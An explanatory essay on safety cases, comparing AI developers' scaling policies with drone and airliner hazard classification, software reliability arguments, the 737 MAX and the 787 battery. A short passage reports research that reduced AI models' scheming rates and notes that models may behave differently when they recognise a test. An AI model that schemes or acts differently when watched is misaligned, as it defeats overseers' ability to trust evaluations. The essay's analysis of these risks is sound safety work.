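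OpenAI responded by making the safeguards for Astra cover unauthorised actions by the model as well as misuse by people. A developer could go further and add a general class based on the size of the possible harm, so that new hazards can be classified as soon as they are discovered. The developer would still have to work out which safeguards make sense, and no classification rule would protect against a hazard that nobody has identified.

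### When the worst class means stopping

OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical status because the company judged that it had adequate safeguards. Assuming the worst credible class is more demanding when nobody knows how to build the safeguards that class requires. Anthropic had not publicly defined ASL-4, the next set of safeguards, when it released Opus 4 under ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic had also ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4, so the missing definition did no immediate harm. It would matter once the company had a model for which it could not rule out ASL-4.

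If the worst credible class requires safeguards that do not exist, this view implies that the developer should stop until they do or until it has ruled the class out. Anthropic originally accepted this. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's first policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures cannot keep up.

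Version 3.0 dropped that general commitment in February 2026. Anthropic gave three connected reasons: ambiguous test results made it hard to convince others of the danger, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. To illustrate the last, it cited a report in which the research organisation RAND considered security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

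The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still commits the company to delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches their level of risk reduction. If only one competitor introduces a better safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily wait.

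Under the old rule, doubt about a model's abilities was a reason to add safeguards, and to stop if there were none. The new rule releases Anthropic from its commitment to delay when it is in doubt about competitors, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outside observers regard the change as a broken commitment.

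Anthropic's argument about competitors has some merit. In the drone calculation, grounding the drone costs the firm money but does the public very little harm. If pausing one AI company let a more reckless one take the lead, the pause would harm the public too, and the break-even probability would rise. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and each one judges for itself whether it applies. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by grounding all aircraft with the same fault, which is why the rule works best when someone other than the developer can enforce it.

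Both companies have held back since then. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company has paused internal training and held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November 2026 to January and attributed the delay to higher safety and security standards, not to any incident. These decisions show that a company can tolerate a temporary delay, but they are weaker evidence that it would wait indefinitely for safeguards nobody knows how to build. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which announced the postponement, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. A policy that leaves the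 company free to decide whether to pause relies only on its willingness.

### The precautionary verdict on the drone

The manager should treat H9 as catastrophic immediately. Suppose the firm's rules for catastrophic hazards require two independent safeguards, both tested before the drone flies. The firm could fit an onboard boundary that keeps the drone away from the helicopters' approach path without using the radio link, and a separate device that cuts the motors and opens a parachute if the drone crosses the boundary. These would protect an air ambulance whether the drone hovers or drifts, so the manager would not have to wait to find out which it does. She would have to log the parachute as a possible hazard to people below, and check where the wind could carry it.

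If the firm can't make the safeguards work, the drone has to stay away from the hospital, as it would under a limited claim. Here, though, the restriction would come from the requirements of the catastrophic class, which no manager could waive by accepting a risk that nobody had measured.

The rule makes no difference to the battery fire, H8, which is already in the catastrophic class. It also doesn't settle H10, the vision software error, which lacks a likelihood, not a severity. The engineers could extend the rule by assuming the worst credible error rate, but they would first have to agree on which rates are credible, and they have no defensible figure to start from.

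She therefore cannot sign "safe to fly" over the town today. She could sign it, including for the hospital, once the new battery design has passed its test, both H9 safeguards work, and the firm has settled the argument about the vision software. H9 would stay open in the log with a date for the analysis, which might eventually let the firm remove the parachute.

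## The view that a hazard can be argued acceptable without a number

The drone firm's staff disagree about whether they can close H10, the vision software error, without a figure for its likelihood. Some safety engineers would tell them to stop looking for that figure.

These engineers distinguish parts that wear out from designs that are wrong. The firm can measure how often a motor bearing fails by running a hundred motors until they break. A software mistake is present in every copy from the first day but has no effect until the drone meets an input that triggers it, such as a thin wire against a white sky. Human error is also hard to measure, because pilots who know they are being watched in a simulator may not respond to warnings as they would at the end of a long shift. On this view, a failure rate for software mistakes or human error would be invented, so the safety case should rest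 on the quality of the design, the controls and the process that produced them.

Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, call an argument without a number qualitative. It shows compliance with rules that have only an indirect link to safety. Other things being equal, they would prefer a proof or, failing that, a statistical argument. Defenders of qualitative arguments reply that complex software rarely allows either.

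### Why testing cannot supply the number

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−rate × T). A tester who wants confidence C that the true rate is below some limit has to run the system until one at exactly that limit would probably have failed, which means until this chance has dropped to 1 − C. Rearranging gives

T = −ln(1 − C) / rate.

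The usual limit for catastrophic failures in airliners is one per billion hours. Showing by testing that an airliner meets this limit, at 95% confidence, takes about three billion hours without a failure, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. That is roughly 340,000 years. If one failure occurs, the test needs about 4.7 billion hours in total.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined ways around this problem. The obvious one is to test many copies at once. They calculated that for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, testing 10,000 copies would still take 114 years, on average, to produce one failure.

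Another approach is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so the ones that remain are rare. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

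In a third approach, separate teams write three versions of the program, and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. For a program that executes once a second, that is about a one in 100 million chance of system failure per hour. But if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, the chance could be as high as one in a hundred. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard, and different programmers get them wrong. Measuring the rate of shared failures directly would take as long as testing the whole system.

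Testing can work for a system that acts rarely and can be checked quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month, each taking a tenth of a second to test, would need only 16 days of testing. Flight controls, however, handle ten or more inputs a second. Faster computers have since made very large simulated tests practical, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the main doubt then becomes whether the simulator and the program that checks the results are correct.

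Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper also gives a simple rule for an observer who starts with no opinion about a program. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of running perfectly for another 1,000, and about one chance in a million of doing so for a billion. Confidence that it will run for a billion hours must come from something other than the test.

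### Levels of rigour

Engineers who can't measure the failure rate can still demand more care where a mistake would do more harm. Three widely used schemes do this in different ways.

| Scheme | What sets the level | What the levels demand | Failure rate attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, for airliner software | The worst effect an error could have | From nothing at Level E, through 26 objectives at Level D, to 71 at Level A | None |
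| IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems in general | How much the system has to reduce the risk | Stricter recommended techniques at each safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4 | For continuous use, from one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours at the lenient end of SIL 1 to one per billion at the strict end of SIL 4 |
| MIL-STD-882E, for American military systems | Severity, and how much control the software has | From safety testing alone to analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code as well as in-depth testing | None |

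The DO-178C objectives include accurate requirements and tests that cover the code. At Level C, the tests have to execute every statement. At Level B they also have to take every branch, and at Level A they also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Littlewood and Strigini quote an earlier edition's reason for setting no failure rates, which was that the available methods of estimating them were not trustworthy enough.

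MIL-STD-882E replaces likelihood with five software control categories. Category 1 software controls something dangerous, and no one can step in safely. Category 2 software leaves time for an independent safeguard to act. Category 3 software gives commands that something else has to complete, and there are redundant protections. Category 4 software only supplies safety-related information, and Category 5 software doesn't affect safety. A team can assign these categories by studying the design, without knowing how often the software fails. The drone's vision software would be in Category 1 if nothing else could stop a collision, and in Category 2 if a separate sensor could.

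A team can meet every objective and still leave a bug in the program. The objectives describe the team's effort, and estimating a failure rate from that effort requires data on how similar efforts turned out. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, finds very little empirical evidence that SIL 4 software achieves the failure rate associated with that level. Littlewood and Strigini were astonished in 2011 that people who used IEC 61508 still did not agree on what meeting a SIL entitled them to claim. Nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property of a program turned out to be false.

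A good track record gives only limited confidence that a method will succeed again. If the method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and the observer began with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten uses, that chance is about 92%. The calculation also assumes that the next project resembles the previous ones, and nobody has a reliable measure of how similar two software projects are.

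Defenders of the levels can cite the service record. According to Rushby, as of 2015 investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to software that failed to meet its requirements, though they had traced some to requirements that were wrong. Bishop shows that this record is far better than tests could have demonstrated in advance. If testing can show only that a system fails less than once in 10,000 hours, then with 100 critical systems per aircraft and 50 million flight hours a year, failures at that rate could cause 500,000 fatal accidents annually. The actual number of airliner accidents from all causes was about 40.

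Careful engineering evidently does produce very reliable software, but regulators need to know that a new system is this reliable before it enters service. Littlewood and Strigini wrote critically that regulators require a very low failure probability, but since nobody can prove that a system meets it, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted".

### Good practice and ALARP

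British safety law partly supports this view, because an organisation can often show that a risk is ALARP without calculating it. HSE's inspectors usually compare the organisation's controls with recognised good practice for that kind of hazard. For example, a factory that fits the standard guard to a common machine does not have to estimate how many injuries the guard will prevent. HSE expects more formal analysis for hazards that are severe, complex or new.

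Good practice is a reasonable substitute for a number when many people have used it and seen the results, so it is weakest for new technology. Engineers have decades of experience with machine guards, but far less with vision software that steers drones between buildings.

Arguing without a number can also encourage a team to stop reducing risk too early. Ashmore (2014), who worked at the British defence laboratory Dstl, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantifying software reliability is important for showing that risks are ALARP. Ashmore adds that a team that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risks. The drone firm might comply with every rule and never notice that a cheap extra sensor would prevent most of the remaining collisions. Ashmore accepts that quantification is unlikely to be practical in every case.

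### The case for numbers

Suppose a regulator will tolerate ten serious accidents per million flight hours, and the drone's other hazards account for six. H10 is acceptable if it adds no more than four, but the word "remote" isn't precise enough to show whether it meets that limit. Verbal ratings also can't be added up, so a drone with fifty "remote" hazards in its log could be likely to crash this year.

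Littlewood and Strigini therefore think it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when a project treats its other risks numerically. If a team cannot show that its software meets the requirement, they would have the team redesign the system to depend less on the software. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry limited this dependence by ruling out the assumption that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection had to have a separate safeguard. Yet by 2011 the protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a requirement a hundred times stricter than the equivalent one for Sizewell B twenty years earlier.

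Some practitioners whom Littlewood and Strigini respect remain firmly opposed to quantification. They think probabilities for design faults are impossible to calculate, and that demanding them wastes money and tempts people to deceive themselves. They have in mind figures like the Nimrod's "once in a million flying hours" for fuel leaks. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the two sides disagree about which practices lead to fewer accidents, which is a question about probabilities. A calculation is also useful when it shows that the evidence supports only a weak claim.

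A team may also be able to defend a bound when it cannot defend an estimate. Bishop offers one that does not use the software's failure rate at all. Let N be the number of dangerous faults, p_fix the chance that engineers find and correct a fault after it causes a failure, and p_acc the chance that a failure leads to an accident. If the operator grounds the whole fleet after each failure until the engineers have attempted a fix, then

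expected accidents over the fleet's life ≤ N × p_acc / p_fix.

Bishop's aircraft example assumes one dangerous fault (N = 1), a 10% chance that engineers fix it after each failure (p_fix = 0.1), and an accident in one failure out of a thousand (p_acc = 0.001). The fault causes ten failures on average before it is fixed, so the expected number of accidents is 0.01. That number roughly doubles if the fleet keeps flying while each fix takes three months. The bound still depends on estimates, and someone has to justify N in particular. Bishop also concedes that the first passengers could face a higher risk than later ones, and that regulators did not accept arguments of this type. But engineers can discuss N, p_acc and p_fix and sometimes measure them, which they cannot do with a rate of one in a billion.

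### Conservative Bayesian inference

Another way to get a bound is to combine a good development process with a modest amount of testing. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, meaning beliefs about how likely each possible failure rate is, and updates it with test results. Assessors seldom have grounds for a complete prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculate with the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the most pessimistic prediction (Salako and Muhammad, 2025, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*).

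Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, because of how carefully the team built a program, that it has no faults. She has no opinion about how often it would fail if it did have faults. The program then handles 1,000 demands (occasions when it has to act) without failing. What is the chance that it handles the next 1,000?

Let q be the chance that a faulty version fails on any one demand. Both versions of the program could have passed the test, so the chance of another 1,000 successes is

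[0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)^2000] / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)^1000].

The assessor doesn't know q, so she uses whichever value makes this smallest. A faulty program with a large q would almost certainly have failed the test already, and one with a tiny q would probably survive the next 1,000 demands too. The worst value is in between, at about one failure in 1,400 demands, so her confidence should be at least 97.4% whatever the true value of q. Before the test, the worst case was 90%. For the next 10,000 demands, the bound is about 93%.

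Rushby uses this reasoning to explain how aviation certification could work without a measured failure rate. A thousand or so test flights cannot support a prediction about the billion flights that airliners of one type may make, but they can support one about a small fleet's first six months. If those months pass without a failure, they support a prediction about a larger fleet over the next six months, and so on.

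This method also uses the levels of rigour in a more defensible way. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that good practice is evidence that software may be free of faults, not that it fails at some particular rate. An assessor could use a team's compliance with DO-178C to support the 90%, and rely on testing for the rest.

However, she still has to justify the 90%, and Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that people often make strong claims for development methods without much evidence. The calculation also assumes that each demand is independent of the last, but a drone that has just misjudged one glass building may well misjudge the next. Salako and Muhammad cite results showing that even small departures from independence can have a significant effect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that when the other evidence is weak, more and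 more failure-free runs can eventually lower a conservative assessor's confidence, because she can take them as evidence of a system that is not quite good enough.

Caution can also increase the amount of testing needed. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) compares methods for deciding how far self-driving cars must travel to show a given fatality rate. In a scenario with 43 deaths during testing, the conservative method required 10 to 20 times as many miles as the others.

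### The same dispute over AI

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find that the vast majority of analyses in the field of safety cases for advanced AI assess dangers qualitatively. They accept qualitative argument as a legitimate method, and expect many of engineering's quantitative techniques to work poorly for systems whose behaviour is so uncertain.

Feakins and colleagues see a parallel between safety integrity levels (SILs) and the levels that AI developers use, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. Engineers set a SIL by assessing how much risk reduction is needed, usually with the backing of industry standards, whereas AI developers set their levels by what a model can do, under voluntary commitments. Feakins and colleagues would like equivalent standards for AI, though they note long-standing reservations about SILs. Such standards would make developers'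 precautions easier to compare, but they would have the same weakness as the engineering standards until someone collected data on how well they worked.

Multiplying likelihood by severity also fails for the worst AI hazards. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a system might end human civilisation, the severity seems infinite, so even a negligible likelihood gives an infinite risk. They suggest using the ALARP test instead. It isn't clear that this helps, because no sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to an infinite risk, so the developer would first have to assign the catastrophe a finite severity.

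Feakins and colleagues mention work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, which reduced the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They read this as an implicit risk-reduction argument, with the remaining scheming as a residual risk that the developer may accept. The percentages compare the model before and after training, but they do not show how often scheming would cause harm in use, especially if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

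Misuse is even harder to quantify, because it depends on what people will try to do. Suppose 1,000 people a year want to use a model for a serious cyberattack, 5% get past its safeguards, and the model's help raises their chance of success from 1% to 3%. The model then causes one extra successful attack a year. If the number of people, the 5% and the increase in the chance of success could each be three times too high or too low, the result could range from one extra attack in 27 years to 27 a year. A range that wide may not settle whether to release the model, but it does show which figure to investigate first. Someone also has to supply the figures, and the language-model estimates that Barrett and colleagues tried for their cyber-misuse argument are no substitute for data on real attacks.

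The testing formulas are also hard to apply to misuse. They require test inputs that resemble the ones the system will receive in use, but an attacker searches for the rare inputs that make the safeguards fail. A million harmless conversations are therefore poor evidence about what a determined attacker could do.

### Closing H10 without a number

On this view, the firm can close H10 if it can explain why a vision error is unlikely to hurt anyone. Following DO-178C would be a demanding way to do this, because a hazardous failure requires Level B, which has almost as many objectives as Level A. If the vision software is a neural network, many of the objectives would also be poorly suited to it, because its behaviour comes more from training data than from code that an engineer can check against a requirement.

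The firm would do better to rely less on the vision software. It could add a simple proximity sensor, with its own short program, that stops the drone before it hits anything, and limit the drone's speed so the sensor always has time to work. Engineers could examine the whole program and test the sensor against wires, glass and branches. They could then record the likelihood of a harmful error as "remote", with their reasons and a rule to reopen the entry after any near miss.

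The firm should still work out what bound on the error rate its flights support. If the drone flies for 1,000 hours without a vision error, the testing formula gives 95% confidence that errors happen less than about once in 330 hours. Although this bound is weak, the firm can use it to work out how much the sensor has to achieve. The flights also have to resemble the intended use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that nobody can reliably predict a program's performance in one environment from tests in another, so flights over open farmland would provide little evidence of how the drone handles overhead wires and glass buildings in town.

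With the sensor tested and the reasons on file, the manager could treat H10 as closed, but she still couldn't sign "safe to fly" over the town because H8 and H9 would still be open. The firm can test the new battery design for H8, so it can't justify relying on argument instead. For H9, the lost radio link near the helipad, the firm hasn't judged how severe an accident would be, and even an engineer willing to do without a likelihood needs to know what the accident would be.

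## Whether classifying every failure before approval is enough: the record in aviation

Airliner certification comes close to putting the strict view into practice. Before a regulator approves a new airliner, the manufacturer has to work out how its systems could fail, give each failure condition a severity class, and show that the condition will be rare enough for its class. A failure condition is an effect of one or more failures on the aircraft, its occupants or other people. An unclassified hazard, like the Nimrod's H73, would have no target to meet, so the manufacturer couldn't show that the design complied.

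The American rule is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, and its European counterpart is CS 25.1309, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set the basic criteria in 1970. The older wording, which CustomsMobile reproduces, had two grades. A failure condition that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" had to be extremely improbable, and one that reduced the abilities of the aircraft or crew had to be improbable. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) replaced these grades with three defined classes (major, hazardous and catastrophic) and brought the rule closer to Europe's. The FAA's accompanying guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, adds a minor class and attaches a number to each.

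| Class | Typical effect | How often it may happen | Guideline limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | One in a thousand |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, or possible injuries to passengers | Remote | One in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to be relied on, or a few deaths or serious injuries | Extremely remote | One in 10 million |
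| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | One in a billion |

A single failure, however unlikely, must also not cause a catastrophic failure condition. Manufacturers therefore can't rely on one highly reliable part if its failure would destroy the aircraft. The FAA added this requirement to the rule only in 2024, but under its longstanding guidance, a single failure could not generally count as extremely improbable.

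The one-in-a-billion limit comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures in their systems caused about a tenth of those. To keep the systems' share at one in ten million, regulators assumed that an airliner has 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each a hundredth of the total. The limit for each condition therefore depends on a guess about how many there are. If a new design had 200, all exactly at the limit, it would comply but have twice the intended risk.

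The limit is also an average over every flight by every aircraft of the type, so a design can meet it even if some flights are dangerous. Suppose a backup valve has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having failed unnoticed, and the main valve fails once in a million hours. The chance of losing both is one in a billion per hour, which is acceptable on average. But an aircraft that takes off with the backup already broken faces a risk a thousand times higher. The 2024 rule therefore adds limits for catastrophes caused by only two failures, one of them hidden. The manufacturer must show that further protection is impractical, that the remaining risk is still "remote" once the hidden failure has happened, and that the chance of a hidden failure is no more than one in a thousand.

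The one-in-a-thousand limit on hidden failures is part of the rule and therefore binding, but the FAA treats the per-flight-hour figures in the table as guidelines. Meeting them is some evidence that a design is safe, but it may not be enough, and the agency also expects engineering judgement.

### How engineers assign the class

Manufacturers begin with a functional hazard assessment, a systematic review of everything the aircraft and its systems are supposed to do. If one function is to show the pilots their airspeed, for example, the engineers ask what would happen if one display went blank, if all of them did, or if one showed the wrong speed without warning. The wrong speed could be worse than a blank screen, because the crew might act on it.

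For each failure condition, they consider the effects on the aircraft, the crew, the passengers and people on the ground, taking into account the stage of flight and aggravating factors such as bad weather or smoke in the cockpit. They must also consider failures together, because conditions that are minor or major separately can be catastrophic in combination. They then assign the condition a class, which determines how rare it must be and how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the function, including the level of care that DO-178C requires for its software. They analyze the actual design in detail later.

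The class is therefore a judgement that engineers make early and should update as the design changes. If it is too low, they can do excellent work later and still design to the wrong safety target.

The boundary between classes is debatable even with good information. Canada's regulator wanted the FAA to treat any failure that could kill someone as catastrophic. The FAA refused because that would have departed from established practice and from the European definition. Manufacturers persuaded the FAA to drop a note that defined the "small number" of deaths in the hazardous class as one. The FAA accepted that it is hard to predict whether a failure would kill one person or several, and that manufacturers have set the boundary differently depending on the size of the aircraft and the fleet.

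The guidance includes one small case of precautionary classification. If a system is supposed to warn the crew of a failure, losing the warning counts as a major failure condition unless the manufacturer can show otherwise.

### What can stay unresolved at approval

The strict rule has several exceptions, and most of them make a specific alternative demand of the manufacturer.

A flight control jam is the clearest example of an unquantified hazard. The FAA exempts jams from its probability limits because it considers calculating their probability impractical. The manufacturer has to assume that a control has jammed in any position it normally reaches, and show that the pilots can still fly and land. The chance that a further failure would then prevent a safe landing must be no more than one in a thousand. The manufacturer need not assume a jam just before touchdown if it has reduced that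 risk as far as practical. The rule supports the view that engineers can deal with a hazard without estimating its likelihood, but it sets a demanding standard, since the aircraft has to survive the jam.

When a design has a novel or unusual feature that the general rules do not cover, the FAA issues "special conditions", extra rules for that aircraft. It did this for more than twenty years for computerised flight controls that change the loads on an aircraft's structure, until the 2024 revision made those conditions a general rule. When the FAA issues a special condition, it openly admits that the ordinary rules have a gap, and it can fill that gap before approval. Its understanding of the new technology limits how well it can do this.

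A manufacturer that does not meet a rule literally can ask for an "equivalent level of safety" finding by showing that something else compensates. Thrust reversers redirect an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing, and the old rule required the aircraft to remain controllable if one deployed in flight. For many models, the FAA instead accepted evidence that an in-flight deployment was extremely improbable, and in 2024 it made this a standard option. One consultancy objected, citing three recent incidents. The FAA replied that these involved false indications or failures of a single lock, and that no reverser had deployed. A manufacturer can also ask for an exemption, which releases it from a requirement.

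Airliners may even take off with a known fault. A master minimum equipment list sets out which items can be out of action and under what limits. For a fault that affects structural strength, the 2024 rule requires adequate margins with the fault present and after the next failure. This resembles flying with a caveat, except that engineers have analysed the fault in advance.

Regulators can also approve software and electronics with known defects, even in airliners. The industry calls the records of these defects open problem reports. EASA's *AMC 20-189 The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2020) gives applicants an acceptable way to manage them. The FAA issued matching guidance in *AC 20-189* (2022) because the existing advice was "inconsistent and incomplete".

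In all these arrangements, somebody has identified the unresolved matter and told the regulator. But on the Boeing 737 MAX, the most important hazard had been classified and appeared to be resolved.

### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the plane was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on a sensor that measured this angle. If the pilots corrected the movement with their trim switches but the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

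According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing classed MCAS activating when it shouldn't as a "major" hazard in normal flight, even if MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could. Boeing reassessed the hazard in March 2016, after changing MCAS to work at lower speeds, and kept the same class.

That class depended on what the pilots would do. Boeing assumed that they would quickly recognise the movement, pull back on the controls and re-trim the aircraft. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off its electric motor. Boeing made these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance.

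Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator. It moved the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would, so the pilots felt the forces and saw the trim wheel turn. But it did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause this movement. A false reading from the sensor would also shake the captain's control column, the usual warning of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. So the pilots in the simulator had a much simpler problem than a real crew would have.

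On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered all but the last few of these movements before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read about 59 degrees higher than the other. The crew apparently switched off the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling back on the controls. Flight data suggest that they later switched the motor back on. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

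A third crew had survived the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. The captain switched off the motor, turned it back on, saw the problem return, switched it off again and flew to the destination. The response Boeing expected was therefore possible, but even this captain did not follow the procedure straight away. The NTSB found that the crews' responses on all three flights differed from what Boeing had assumed.

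The class mattered because it affected whether the design could depend on a single sensor. The first two safety issues in the FAA's review (2021) are the use of a single airflow sensor and the repeated commands from MCAS. A single failure is allowed to cause a "major" condition if that failure is rare enough. If Boeing had classed the condition as catastrophic, *System Design and Analysis* (FAA, 1988), the guidance it was following, would normally have ruled out a design that one bad sensor could defeat.

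After the first crash, the FAA had to decide whether the fleet could keep flying. On 7 November 2018 it issued an emergency directive in which it described the symptoms of a false sensor reading and told crews to switch off the stabiliser motor and leave it off. In December it made a formal risk assessment, estimating about 15 further fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the fault, and let the aircraft keep flying. A House of Representatives committee later published that assessment. The FAA was evidently relying on the new instructions to reduce the risk until Boeing had changed the software, but the instructions again depended on pilots diagnosing the fault under pressure. The second crash happened four months after the directive.

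Congress asked the National Academies of Sciences to review how the FAA assesses such risks. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reports that the panel made 13 recommendations and that the FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 assessment with it. The refusal is hard to justify, since that assessment was the reason for the review.

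The weakness in Boeing's assumptions was also an old one. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and the industry concluded that existing ways of assessing human error were not very satisfactory. Under the FAA's current guidance, manufacturers should verify that crews will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to respond in time, and should consider what happens if they respond late or not at all. But the FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew error. If a warning is recognisable and the workload isn't excessive, the manufacturer may still assume that the crew will do the right thing, which is the assumption that failed on the 737 MAX, although it is now better tested.

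### The 787 battery

On 7 January 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in an empty Japan Airlines Boeing 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later, a battery on an All Nippon Airways 787 failed in flight over Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. Nobody died, but regulators grounded the fleet.

Boeing had predicted that a battery would vent, releasing smoke or hot electrolyte, less than once in ten million flight hours. The fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. At the predicted rate, the expected number of events was at most 0.01, and the chance of two or more was about one in 20,000. A wrong estimate is a far more likely explanation than bad luck.

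Boeing had considered a short circuit inside a battery cell and concluded that the cell might release smoke but would not catch fire. It thought only overcharging could cause a fire, so its strongest protection was against overcharging. In its 2014 report on the Boston fire, the NTSB concluded that an internal short circuit had overheated one cell and that the heat had spread to the others. Boeing had therefore underestimated how bad a short circuit could be, as well as how often a battery would vent.

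The NTSB recommended that the FAA train its engineers to check that manufacturers justify their assumptions, data and methods when a design includes new technology. The FAA put corresponding advice in its 2024 guidance. Boeing changed the battery and put it in a steel enclosure that vents smoke and gas out of the aircraft. Like the rule on jammed controls, the enclosure protects people even if the engineers are wrong about how often the failure will happen.

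### Whether "unclassified" would have drawn more scrutiny

On the Nimrod, the fire hazard was still unclassified when BAE Systems handed over its work. On the 737 MAX and the 787, Boeing had completed the entries, but they contained errors. A rule that forbids approval with blank entries would have stopped the Nimrod's safety case but neither of Boeing's.

Boeing might have done better to leave the MCAS entry blank, because classifying the failure as "major" made it seem that the question of pilot response had been answered. The FAA could not have accepted an unclassified failure condition, which has no probability target, so somebody would have had to find out how pilots respond to a false sensor reading and all the alerts it triggers. A simulator session with the stick shaker running might have been enough to change the classification.

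But people leave an entry blank only when they know they are unsure. Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots on every model, with the regulator's agreement, so its engineers had little reason to doubt them. Acknowledging uncertainty also does not guarantee a correct estimate. In 2007 the FAA issued special conditions for the 787's lithium-ion batteries because its existing rules did not cover them. Everyone knew the technology was new, and it received extra scrutiny, but the estimate was still wrong.

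A more useful requirement would be to record, beside each class, the assumption that would change it if false and the evidence for that assumption. The MCAS entry might have read "major, if pilots recognise the fault within a few seconds; tested without the other alerts". An assessor who follows Bloomfield and Rushby could treat the absence of the other alerts from the tests as a defeater. Someone who prefers precautionary classification could ask what the class would be if the pilots did not recognise the fault, and design for that. Either approach would probably have drawn attention to MCAS's reliance on a single sensor.

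Airliners still have an excellent safety record under strict classification, and the ban on single failures that would be catastrophic protects passengers even when a probability estimate is badly wrong. But the ban applies only if engineers recognise that the outcome would be catastrophic, so the severity class needs more independent checking than the numbers that follow from it.

### Air traffic control and drones

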